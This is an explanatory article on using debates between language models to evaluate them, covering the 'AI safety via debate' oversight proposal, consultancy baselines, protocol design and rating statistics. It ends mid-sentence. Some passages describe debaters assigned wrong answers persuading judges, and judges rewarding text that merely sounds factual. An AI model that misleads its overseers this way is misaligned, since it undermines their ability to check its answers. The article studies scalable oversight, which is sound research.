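# Debate as a test of AI models, and what it shows when versions of one model compete

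## What a debate evaluation is

A debate evaluation is a test in which two language models (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) argue opposite sides of a question and a judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. Researchers use the verdicts to rank models by skill in argument and by persuasiveness, which is how far a speaker moves a listener's verdict or belief, whether or not the speaker is right. The test can also compare a new release of a model with the one it replaces.

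In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 debate its successor, Llama 3, using the 70-billion-parameter version of each. One of the questions was whether hockey should allow fighting. Llama 3 opened for one side and Llama 2 answered for the other. Each spoke twice, and OpenAI's GPT-4 read the transcript and gave marks out of ten. Llama 2 won 9 to 8. When the researchers reran the debate with the places exchanged, Llama 3 won 8 to 7. The model that spoke second won both times, so the first result alone was not enough to show that Llama 2 was the better debater.

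A self-match, in which Llama 2 debated a copy of itself on the same question, gives further reason to attribute the wins to speaking order. Neither copy should have an edge, yet the second speaker again won both debates. The first verdict therefore shows only that GPT-4, reading one transcript under one set of instructions, preferred the second speaker's text. Even if one model won both when speaking first and when speaking second, that would not show whether it knew more about hockey or would change the mind of anyone who watches the sport.

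### Three uses of debate between models

Debate between AI systems began as a proposal for supervising them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked how a person could judge the answers of a system that knows more than the person does. In their game, two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. One debater wins exactly when the other loses, and the debaters are trained to win. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the authors left for experiments to test.

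"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a traveller on where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, without listing everything that bears on the choice.

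Debate can also be described mathematically. Suppose the judge can run only a quick check, H, on a question q. A single speaker can convince this judge of any claim that has a short proof x for which H(q, x) is true. The problems that can be settled this way form the class NP. With an opponent present, the speaker needs an x for which H(q, x, y) is true for every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues called this only an analogy and did not expect any practical learning method to reach all of PSPACE.

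It is still unclear whether debate works with real judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debates and 57.6% afterwards, while weaker models acting as judges mostly showed no comparable gain.

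A separate line of work uses debate to get better answers, without declaring a winner. Several copies of a model propose answers, read one another's reasoning and converge. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes a 2023 paper in which copies that debated this way were accurate more often. According to *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026), however, later tests found that such discussions can converge on shared misconceptions or do worse than one model reasoning alone.

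A debate evaluation measures the debaters. It pits different models against each other before the same judge and records who wins. A supervision experiment usually pits equals against each other, often copies of one model, and tests whether the judge reaches the truth. Supervision experiments are relevant here when they also record how well each debater did. Irving and colleagues observed in passing that an amateur Go player can guess which of two professionals is stronger by watching them play one game, without being able to evaluate the moves. The comparison is too favorable to debate, because the rules of Go determine who won, while in a debate somebody has to decide.

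### The parts of a protocol

A protocol starts from a motion, the statement or question on which the two sides differ. Moniri and colleagues used 25 open questions, on topics ranging from employers' vaccine mandates to whether Santa Claus exists. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) used exam questions. One debater defends the official answer, and the other is told that this answer is wrong and must propose and defend a different one. In *Auto-Arena* (2025), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had a model write new questions for each tournament, to lower the risk that the questions were in a contestant's training data.

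The organisers then assign the sides. Moniri and colleagues instruct each model to support its side "zealously", and some instruction of this kind seems necessary. Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position and express it in different words, so they required each debater to argue one position consistently.

Debaters can take turns or speak at the same time. When they take turns, the second speaker has always seen the first speaker's latest argument. Carro and colleagues avoided this by having both debaters write simultaneously in every round, each seeing only the earlier rounds. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) combined the two formats. Its debaters were people who had read a short story and argued over a question about it before a judge who had not read it. They wrote their opening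 speeches without seeing each other's, then took turns. The judge saw each pair of speeches only once both were in, because the debater with the wrong answer often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed who that was.

Papers define "round" differently. Moniri and colleagues count each speech as a round, so their four rounds give each debater two speeches. In Carro and colleagues' design, each debater gives three speeches over three rounds. Cao and Zhao let the judge call for another round, up to a maximum of five, and if there is still no decision, the defender of the official answer wins.

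Length limits save money and keep debaters from gaining an advantage by writing more. Zhao and colleagues cut off any speech that exceeds the limit, since model judges tend to rate longer answers higher. Carro and colleagues allow 100 words a turn, and Michael and colleagues allow 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be verified quotations from the story. Moniri and colleagues only ask for concision, so a wordier model can still give longer speeches. The organisers must also decide how to produce each speech, because a model's text varies from run to run. They can take the first draft or use best-of-N sampling, which means generating N candidate speeches and entering the one that a scoring model rates highest.

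The judge also gets instructions. As a judge, GPT-4 was told to weigh clarity, use of evidence, rebuttal, logical consistency, persuasiveness, conciseness and coherence, but not what to do when these criteria conflict. Cao and Zhao withhold the official answer from their judge. Zhao and colleagues use a committee of five models that discuss the debate and then vote. They exclude any model from the same family as a contestant to guard against same-family preference, a judge model's tendency to favour text from itself or from its maker's other models.

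A verdict may be a bare choice of winner, but it can carry more. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, in *This House Debates AI*, collected win-or-loss judgments from five raters per debate, together with scores from 0 to 100 on eleven dimensions. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for probabilities and scored them by

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends 80% sure of the right answer scores about −0.42. One who ends 99% sure of the wrong answer scores below −6, so bluffing is expensive. In a tournament, organisers often turn the verdicts into a Bradley–Terry rating, a score fitted to wins and losses so that the gap between two models gives the expected win rate.

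In the final step, the debaters swap sides and debate the same motion again. The two debates together make one matchup. Moniri and colleagues credit a model with the motion if it wins both debates (in their tables a win and a draw also suffice) and otherwise record a tie. In their contest between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the same seat won both debates on 15 of the 25 motions, whichever model sat in it. Without the swap, each of those 15 motions would have counted as a win for one of the models. The first seat won twice on whether golf is a sport, and the second seat won twice on Santa Claus. The second speaker always argues the second side in this design, so a single motion can't show whether the side or the last word gave the advantage. But the first seat was favoured on seven motions and the second on eight, which a general advantage for the last word would not produce. Some motions are easier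 to argue from one side.

### Consultancy, the usual baseline

To measure how much the opponent contributes to a debate's result, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single speaker argues to the judge and answers the judge's questions. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy, assigned the consultant the correct answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise. They let the consultant write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge received the same amount of argument in both formats. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the researchers found no difference between the two formats.

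They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers and may reward those that only sound true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024) added a baseline in which the judge answers without help. Debate beat consultancy on all their tasks when the consultant's side was chosen at random, but it reliably beat the unaided judge only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked.

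Consultancy lets someone comparing two releases measure how well each one persuades a judge without an opponent, an ability that debate mixes with others. A model that can talk a judge into a wrong answer when nobody objects may do much worse against an opponent who points out the flaw in its argument.

### What counts as two versions

A version pair is an older model and its successor from the same model family and product tier, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In the blog post *Opus 4.8 vs 4.7*, the developer 3h4x (2026) notes that the two have the same price, input length limit and programming interface. They were released about six weeks apart, according to thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*. But they differ as debaters. Anthropic writes, in notes that 3h4x quotes, that the newer model "narrates more" and is "more willing to push back". Both habits could sway a judge even if the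 quality of the model's reasoning had not changed.

Several other comparisons resemble one between versions of a model. The three Gemma 3 models tested in *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) differ in size, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini differ in tier. A single release can also run at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Comparing a new release at high effort with an old one at low effort tests both the release and the setting. Makers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so careful experimenters record a dated snapshot, as Zhao and colleagues do with GPT-4o-2024-05-13.

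By this standard, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the best-known pairing in Moniri and colleagues, are doubtful as two versions of one model. Both snapshots have the same date stamp, 0125, and OpenAI was selling them side by side at different prices. Llama 2 and Llama 3, both at 70 billion parameters, are a much clearer example of a version pair.

### Why researchers turned to debate

The standard way to compare models is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. As models have improved, their scores on one benchmark after another have approached the maximum, and by the time of Opus 4.8 thezvi described many of the standard benchmarks as close to saturation. When every recent model scores near the top, the scores of two versions of one model can differ only slightly.

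Fixed questions also leak into training data. When Cao and Zhao trained a small Llama model on the test questions themselves, its accuracy rose from 50% to 82%, but it did worse in debates about the same questions. Writing new questions takes a lot of work, and one recent exam, Humanity's Last Exam, took nearly a thousand experts. Asking people to compare models directly avoids the leak, but Zhao and colleagues report that votes for new models come in slowly on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous answers. A debate judged by a model needs neither new exam questions nor voters, and it should get harder as the opponent gets stronger.

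A debate becomes a harder test only if the opponent challenges the model's arguments forcefully. *Social Reasoning in Machines* warns that adversarial debate alone does not put enough pressure on models for accurate benchmarking, so its test used critics of various sizes from several model families.

### What a win might measure

A debater may win because it knows more, since a debater who has the facts can catch an opponent's error. In Cao and Zhao's tournament of eleven models, the ranking by debate wins mostly stayed within a place or two of the ranking by exam accuracy. But Claude 3.5 Haiku won 621 debates to GPT-4o's 581, even though it answered 60% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 72%. With only 50 questions, that gap in accuracy is six questions, so the reversal is suggestive at most.

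A debater may also win by arguing better from the same knowledge, choosing the right point to attack and noticing what the other side left unanswered. Michael and colleagues found that debaters can lack this skill even when they have the knowledge. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the correct answer had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence, even though they could search the whole story.

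The remaining possibility is that the winner suited this particular judge. Moniri and colleagues accept that a weak judge rewards whichever model convincingly appears factual, whether or not it is, and add that human voters do the same. *Debatable Intelligence*, by Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, compared model judges with people on more than 600 debate speeches and found that the larger models come close to individual human ratings in some respects but differ substantially from people in their overall judging behaviour. Having each model argue from both seats cancels only a bias towards a seat, although Moniri and colleagues hold that it prevents the judge from biasing the contest at all. If the judge likes numbered points and a confident tone, and the new release writes that way but the old one did not, the new release will have an advantage from either seat.

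## How judged debates become ratings, and how precise they are

Each verdict covers one debate between two models. To rank a dozen models, or to measure how far a new release is ahead of an old one, organisers have to combine many verdicts into ratings on a single scale. They usually use the Bradley–Terry method, published in 1952. Elo, from chess, and TrueSkill, from video games, are closely related methods.

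### From wins to ratings

Give each language model i a positive number π_i, its strength, and suppose that the chance of i beating j is

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

The odds that i beats j are then π_i/π_j, and odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If A beats B twice for every loss, and B beats C three times for every loss, A should beat C six times for every loss, or 86% of the time. This is a strong assumption, because it sets the odds between A and C even if they have never debated each other.

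Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Define a rating as r = 400 × log₁₀ π. The odds become 10^(gap/400), where the gap is one model's rating minus the other's, and

win probability = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated side 64%, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%. The 400-point scale is a chess convention. Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction, so only the differences between ratings matter.

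A program fits the ratings by finding the values that make the observed results most probable. For each pair of models, it raises the predicted probability of each one beating the other to the number of times that happened, and it maximises the product of all these terms. With two models, the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(wins/losses), so a score of 60 to 40 means a gap of about 70 points. With more models, each model's expected number of wins under the fitted ratings equals its actual number.

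Some sets of debate results can't be converted into finite ratings on a single scale. A model that has won every debate would need an infinite rating, and two groups of models that have never debated each other have no common scale. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of the voting site Chatbot Arena, gives the general condition for a solution, which is that however the models are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other.

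### Elo and TrueSkill

Elo uses the same probability formula but updates the ratings after every contest:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − p).

Here S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the win probability implied by the old ratings, and K scales the rating change. Take two models that both start at 1500, with K at 32. The winner of their first debate goes to 1516 and the loser to 1484. If the loser wins the second debate, the first winner drops to 1498.5, because a loss to a lower-rated opponent takes away more than 16 points. If it had lost first and won second, it would have finished at 1501.5. Bradley–Terry uses all the results at once and rates the two models equal in either case. A fixed snapshot of a language model does not improve between debates, so the reason for giving more weight to an improving chess player's recent games does not apply to it.

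TrueSkill, which its designers built to match players on Xbox Live, stores two numbers for each model: an estimated skill r and an uncertainty σ. In each contest both sides perform somewhat above or below their skill, with a typical scatter β, and the better performance wins. The chance that i beats j is

Φ((r_i − r_j − ε) / √(2β² + σ_i² + σ_j²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ε is a margin for ties. After each result the program recalculates both skills and both uncertainties by Bayes' rule. A newcomer with a large σ moves a long way after a few debates, while an established model hardly moves. Bradley–Terry ratings can carry error margins too, but the analyst works them out after the fit, and they play no part in it.

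### What a tie is worth

Elo counts a tie as half a win (S = 0.5), which pulls the two ratings together. The original Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, so Chatbot Arena enters each one as a win plus a loss. In TrueSkill, a tie means the two performances fell within a margin ε of each other. All these systems treat a tie as evidence that the models are about equally good.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested that reading on three sets of arena votes, in which ties made up 30 to 40% of the results. They took the votes in order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings before updating them. When they skipped the updates for ties, predictions improved by 0.5 to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though the outcomes to predict still included ties. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not improve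 predictions. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on how likely a tie was.

Those votes compared single answers, but the point probably applies more strongly to debates. When the organisers swap sides and call a split result a tie, the tie may only mean that one side of the motion was easier to argue. Suppose two versions meet on 25 motions, the newer one wins 6, the older one wins 4, and 15 are ties. Leaving out the ties puts the newer model 70 rating points ahead, while counting each tie as half a win puts it 28 points ahead. Both calculations are valid, but they measure different things, so a rating means little unless its publisher states which rule produced it. Letting the judge declare a tie doesn't solve the problem. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating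 Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that this option made model judges more sensitive to the order in which they read two answers.

### How many matchups it takes to see a gap

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered the same model in Chatbot Arena twice, under two names. The copies were rated 1069 and 1052, 17 points apart. A real gap of 17 points would be worth having, because the better model would win 52.4% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−17/400)) = 0.524). But it takes many contests to tell such a gap from luck.

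Suppose two versions debate head to head and the analyst counts only matchups with a winner. The test should raise a false alarm for equal models 5% of the time, and it should catch a real gap 80% of the time. The number of matchups needed is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²,

where p is the better model's true win rate. The numerator barely changes with p, so nearly everything depends on the denominator. For p = 0.524 the answer is roughly 3,300.

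| True gap in points | Better model's win rate | Win-or-lose matchups needed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 52.4% | 3,300 |
| 35 | 55.0% | 780 |
| 70 | 59.9% | 200 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 27 |

Detecting a rating gap half as large takes about four times as many matchups. Ties raise the number further. If 60% of matchups ended in a tie, as in Moniri and colleagues' contest between Llama 2 and Llama 3, collecting 3,300 with a winner would take about 8,200 matchups, or 16,400 debates. A test with 25 motions and no ties could reliably detect only gaps of about 200 points or more.

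The formula also treats every matchup as an independent trial. Rerunning the same 25 motions a hundred times would produce 2,500 matchups but little evidence about how the models compare on other motions.

### The error on a single rating

Suppose a model has played 100 matchups, without ties, against equally strong opponents whose ratings are already well known. Its win rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. Near an even score, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 6.9 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 34.7 points. A 95% interval extends 68 points on either side of the estimated rating.

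Lopsided matchups give less precise ratings. If a model beats its opponents 90% of the time, its rating still has a standard error of 58 points after 100 matchups, because another win against a weak opponent reveals little about how much better the model is. Organisers who want to tell two strong releases apart can therefore learn more from matchups against opponents of similar strength.

Evaluators should also have the two releases debate each other. A direct contest of 100 matchups measures the rating gap between them with a standard error of 34.7 points. If each release instead plays 100 matchups against a common pool, for 200 in all, the gap has a standard error of 49 points because the errors of the two ratings combine. Matching the precision of the direct contest this way takes 400 matchups.

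The two copies in Chatbot Arena had far more votes than this, and their scores still had margins of about 20 points in each direction. With margins that size, the scores of two identical models could differ by about 30 points through luck, so the 17-point gap between the copies is not unusual. All these margins cover only luck in the sample of contests. Changing the prompt or generating a speech again can move the results further.

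### Cycles and inferred gaps

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Bradley–Terry gives all three the same rating, so it wrongly predicts an even contest for every pair. No other set of ratings would fit better, because the rating differences A − B, B − C and C − A must add up to zero, and matching the results would require all three to be positive.

Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles by having models judge pairs of written answers. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of the instructions when the three answering models were far apart in ability, and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was inconsistent on 21 to 23% regardless of the gap. The order of the answers caused some of the inconsistency, but GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even when its preferences stayed the same in both orders. Two releases of one model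 are likely to be close in ability, the condition in which GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent more often.

Much of this disappeared in the averages. Across 20 models, with every comparison run in both orders, the researchers found no full cycle in the overall win rates, but they did find smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4-Turbo, this time as a contestant, scored exactly 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If the results were consistent, GPT-4-Turbo would also have scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 72%. In rating points, the two OpenAI models are level when compared directly, but GPT-4-Turbo is 33 points ahead when they are compared through Claude 3 Opus. The four-percentage-point difference could be chance, but a developer checking whether GPT-4o improved on GPT-4-Turbo would get a different answer from each comparison.

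Rankings that compare every model with a single opponent are affected most. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the common opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Having every model play every other and fitting Bradley–Terry ratings raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%, after a correction for answer length. The gain is small, but the ranking no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of opponent.

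Debates may rank models more consistently. Cao and Zhao found only one marginal violation of a consistent order among the 55 pairings in their debate tournament, after combining each model's results from both sides. They conclude that a new model that beats A and loses to B almost certainly ranks between them, so a few well-chosen opponents are enough to place it. But their eleven models ranged from Mistral 7B to DeepSeek V3, and a clear order is easy to find when the stronger model typically wins 70 to 90% of the time. The result is weaker evidence that debates can reliably order two neighbouring releases.

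An inferred gap is also less reliable when the questions change over time. Organisers often retire an old release around the time its successor arrives, so the old release's rating comes from older questions. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of Chatbot Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped receiving votes. They simulated the effect with four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. When the mix of tasks shifted halfway through, retiring one model before the shift changed the final order of all four. A new release can therefore gain on its predecessor without being any better at the motions both faced.

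### Tests of the rating methods

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, tested several rating methods on the same two datasets. One held about 245,000 votes from Chatbot Arena on 57 models, some with fewer than 1,000 contests and some with more than 30,000. The other, SLAM, held 2,858 contests among eleven models, each with just over 500. The methods included Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko (a version of Elo that tracks uncertainty) and a Markov chain method, in which imaginary voters move from model to model and tend to end up on winners.

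One test covered every trio in which one model had beaten a second and the second had beaten a third, and checked whether the final ranking kept that order. Bradley–Terry kept it for 77% of these trios in the arena data, compared with 68% for Elo, 57% for Glicko and 51% for the Markov chain. On SLAM, it led Elo by only 57% to 53%. Eleven models form just 165 trios, so that lead amounts to only a few trios.

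In another test, Daynauth and colleagues fitted the ratings to three quarters of the data and used them to predict how many contests each model would win in the remaining quarter. On a scale from 0 to 1, Elo's predictions scored highest on the arena data at 0.90, followed by Glicko at 0.88, Bradley–Terry at 0.82 and the Markov chain at 0.77. On SLAM, all four scored 0.87 or 0.88.

Even so, the researchers recommend against Elo, because its rankings depended heavily on K and on the order of the contests. When they averaged Elo ratings over 10,000 random orderings and then repeated the process, two of the models swapped ranks. Bradley–Terry doesn't use K or depend on the order of contests, and they recommend it for small datasets and for large ones with evenly spread contests. They prefer Glicko for large, uneven datasets.

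Elo won the prediction test by Daynauth and colleagues, but Tang and colleagues found it the worst of four systems, typically 3.6 percentage points behind Bradley–Terry, Glicko-2 and TrueSkill. Tang and colleagues scored the prediction for each next contest, including ties, while Daynauth and colleagues compared total wins. The next contest is closer to what someone choosing between two models wants to know, so the finding of Tang and colleagues should count for more here.

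The choice of rating formula matters less for a debate tournament than either paper might suggest. Organisers usually schedule the same number of debates for every pair, which makes the data resemble SLAM, where ranking by win rate correlated at 0.91 or higher with the ranking from every method. The number of debates limits the precision of the ratings more than the formula does.

### Did one new model disturb the ratings?

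Cao and Zhao chose TrueSkill over Bradley–Terry for their debate benchmark because Bradley–Terry seemed unstable. After rating eleven models, they added a twelfth, the copy of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on the test questions. DeepSeek V3's Bradley–Terry score rose from 1963.0 to 1981.0, while its TrueSkill score moved only from 492.0 to 489.4.

Their other numbers weaken the complaint. All eleven original models rose, by between 18 and 28 points, mostly because the scores average 1500 both before and after the addition. The new model came in at 1244, 256 points below that average, so the other eleven had to rise by an average of 256/11, or about 23 points, to compensate. Raising all the old ratings by the same amount doesn't change any prediction about which of those models would beat which.

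The gaps did change a little. DeepSeek V3's lead over the runner-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shrank by 6%, from 82 points to 77. Under TrueSkill, the same lead shrank by 11%, from 23.9 to 21.2. Since only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, TrueSkill was the less stable method, at least for the top two models.

These Bradley–Terry points are also smaller than ordinary Elo points. On the usual scale, DeepSeek V3's 720-point lead over the original Llama 3.1 8B would mean winning 98% of their debates, but it won 83%. The scores make sense if Cao and Zhao multiplied natural logarithms by 400, instead of base-10 logarithms. The scores would then predict that DeepSeek V3 wins 759 of its 1,000 debates, which is exactly how many it won. A point on their scale is therefore worth about 0.43 of an ordinary Elo point. The lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 36 ordinary points to 33, and the expected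 win rate from 55.1% to 54.8%. Even if every debate counts as independent, the standard error of that lead is about 17 ordinary points, so the change is far too small to matter.

The complaint still partly applies when someone quotes a score on its own. A reader who saw DeepSeek V3 at 1963 one month and 1981 the next might think it had improved. The solution is to fix one model's rating and measure the others relative to it. With Mistral 7B held at its original 1015, adding the new model would have moved DeepSeek V3 from 1963 to 1957.

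### Publishing the best of many

The errors described so far are as likely to raise a model's rating as to lower it. But when a developer tests several variants in private and publishes only the one with the highest score, the error tends to raise the published rating. Each measured rating is true skill plus luck, and the highest of several probably includes some good luck. Its expected value is therefore higher than that of a single entry, even if all the variants are identical.

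Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let makers do this. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, they identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4. They reported that the one model that came out of these tests entered the public ranking in second place. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points, although a summary in the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

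In a test on the live site, two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The model's maker could have gained four places by publishing only the copy that happened to score higher. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It denied any preferential treatment, arguing that any maker may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, and noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. It also objected that the simulation's result depended on how widely the researchers chose to spread the variants' scores. LMArena's own simulation, based on arena data, put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. A rough check supports that estimate. With 3,000 votes,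 a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical entries should be rated a little over two standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes real ability from luck, which the critics' simulation does not clearly separate. If variants differ in real ability, choosing the best one is legitimate, and its higher score is deserved. Only the part of the score due to luck is bias, and it shrinks as new votes come in.

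This answers the charge of inflated scores better than the charge of unfairness. A maker that can test 27 variants will usually find one that the site's voters prefer to a rival's single entry, even if the rival's models are better on average. The operators' first reply to the paper was, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, objected that this ignores the main problem, which is that makers can still pick the top scorer and leave the other scores unpublished, and so are encouraged to optimize for the leaderboard. LMArena has since said that when a maker has tested more than ten models in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

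Choosing the highest-rated of several variants inflates ratings far more in debate tournaments, because they rest on far fewer contests. With 100 matchups per variant and a standard error of 34.7 points, the best of ten identical variants would be rated about 53 points too high on average. If a developer chose its new model that way but had entered the old one only once, a gap of that size would imply that the new model wins 58% of debates between them, even if the two were equally good. Rating the chosen variant only on new debates removes the bias.

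## Tournaments on open questions, and how new releases fared against old

In 2024, Moniri and colleagues ran a debate tournament for nine language models, all of which now have successors. Meta's Llama 2 competed in three sizes and Llama 3 in one. The other five were Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two Vicuna chatbots that outside researchers had built from Llama models. Each of the 36 pairs debated the same 25 open questions twice, swapping roles the second time, for a total of 1,800 debates. GPT-4 was the judge.

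### Llama and GPT across a generation

The newer model won clearly in both families. Llama 3 won nine topics against the Llama 2 model of the same size and lost none, and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 14 topics to 1. The other topics were draws. If the two models were equal and each topic with a winner were a coin flip, a score as lopsided as 9–0 would occur by chance 0.4% of the time, and one as lopsided as 14–1 about 0.1% of the time.

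The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 also beat the 7-billion-parameter version 9–0. In this tournament, then, moving from Llama 2 to Llama 3 helped about as much as a tenfold increase in size.

GPT-4's win is harder to interpret because the same snapshot of GPT-4 both debated and judged, and its verdicts may have favored its own text. When the researchers reran one Llama 2 model's debates with Llama 3 as the judge, GPT-4 still won by 21 topics to none. GPT-4's high rank therefore probably didn't result from its own verdicts, but the rerun didn't include its debates with GPT-3.5.

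Llama 2 and Llama 3 also faced some of the same opponents, which provides another check on Llama 3's win. The table shows the topics each 70-billion-parameter model won and lost against six of them. The last column converts the two scores into Llama 3's lead in rating points, counting a draw as half a win.

| Opponent | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3's implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0–21 | 0–13 | 224 |
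| GPT-3.5 | 1–2 | 5–0 | 84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2–1 | 6–0 | 71 |
| Vicuna 13B | 12–0 | 17–0 | 106 |
| Vicuna 7B | 13–0 | 23–0 | 352 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9–0 | 11–0 | 33 |

Llama 3 did better than Llama 2 against all six opponents, which leaves little doubt that GPT-4's judgments favored its debating. The size of the lead is much less certain, with estimates ranging from 33 to 352 points and the direct contest between the two giving 131. With only 25 topics, each one has a large effect. If Llama 3 had drawn one more topic with Vicuna 7B instead of winning it, the highest estimate would have dropped by 74 points.

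### What identical copies show about luck

Moniri and colleagues matched every model against a copy of itself. A copy could win a topic only by chance, either in the text the model produced or in the judge's verdict. GPT-3.5's copies won the most topics, splitting them 3–2. Mixtral's copies finished 3–1 and GPT-4's 2–2. Across the nine models, one copy or the other won about one topic in ten.

Some contests between different models look like these self-matches. Llama 2 70B beat Mixtral 2–1 and lost to GPT-3.5 1–2, scores that give no reason to rank the three. GPT-3.5's 3–0 win over Mixtral is hardly better evidence, because if coin flips decided the debates, one side would win 3–0 a quarter of the time.

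The copies also drew far more often than pure luck would predict. If every verdict were a coin flip, one copy would win both debates on half of the topics, or 12 or 13 out of 25. The actual average was two or three. Suppose that each topic favours one seat, and that the model in that seat wins with probability p. The chance that one copy wins from both seats is then

2p(1 − p),

which comes to 10% when p is about 0.95. This is a rough estimate, since it treats all topics as equally lopsided and ignores single debates that the judge called a draw. Still, it suggests that when two models were equally good, the topic and the seat settled nearly every debate.

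A better model can overcome that disadvantage if it is far enough ahead. GPT-4 and Vicuna 7B drew only one of their 25 topics, because GPT-4 usually won from the weaker seat too. Draws in this tournament therefore suggest that two models are closely matched. Tang and colleagues found almost no link between draws and closeness in votes on single answers, where models don't swap sides. Their advice to ignore draws when updating ratings may not suit side-swapped debates, where counting a draw as half a win seems more reasonable.

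### Agreement with human votes

To check whether their debate ranking was meaningful, Moniri and colleagues compared it with the Chatbot Arena ranking from June 2024. They measured the disagreement with the Kendall tau distance, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. The distance was 0.0833, so the rankings disagreed about three of the 36 possible pairs among the nine models.

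That is good agreement, but the models were easy to tell apart, ranging from chatbots with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4. Almost any sensible test would rank most pairs of them the same way. Agreement with Chatbot Arena also doesn't show that debates measure skill in argument. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for the main reason behind each verdict, its answer was most often clarity or coherence, and Chatbot Arena's visitors may well reward the same qualities in ordinary answers.

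Zhao and colleagues compared the results of a different kind of tournament, Auto-Arena, with the same human votes. The model-written questions fall into eight categories, from role-play to mathematics. Two contestants answer each question, criticise each other's answers and ask follow-up questions over three rounds. The committee of five models then votes.

This form of debate is looser because nobody assigns the sides. Both contestants can give the same correct answer, as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku did on a question about infinite series. Judges who saw only the first answers called it a tie. After the full exchange they preferred GPT-4 Turbo, which had explained the theory better. In another debate, Yi-34B miscounted the ways to arrange the letters of "LETTER". Claude 3 Haiku found the mistakes and asked about "BANANA", and Yi-34B repeated one of them.

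The researchers checked how much these exchanges helped. Among nine models, Auto-Arena's ranking had a correlation of 91.67% with Chatbot Arena's. When the committee saw only the first answers, the correlation was 86.67%. The formula for this kind of correlation is

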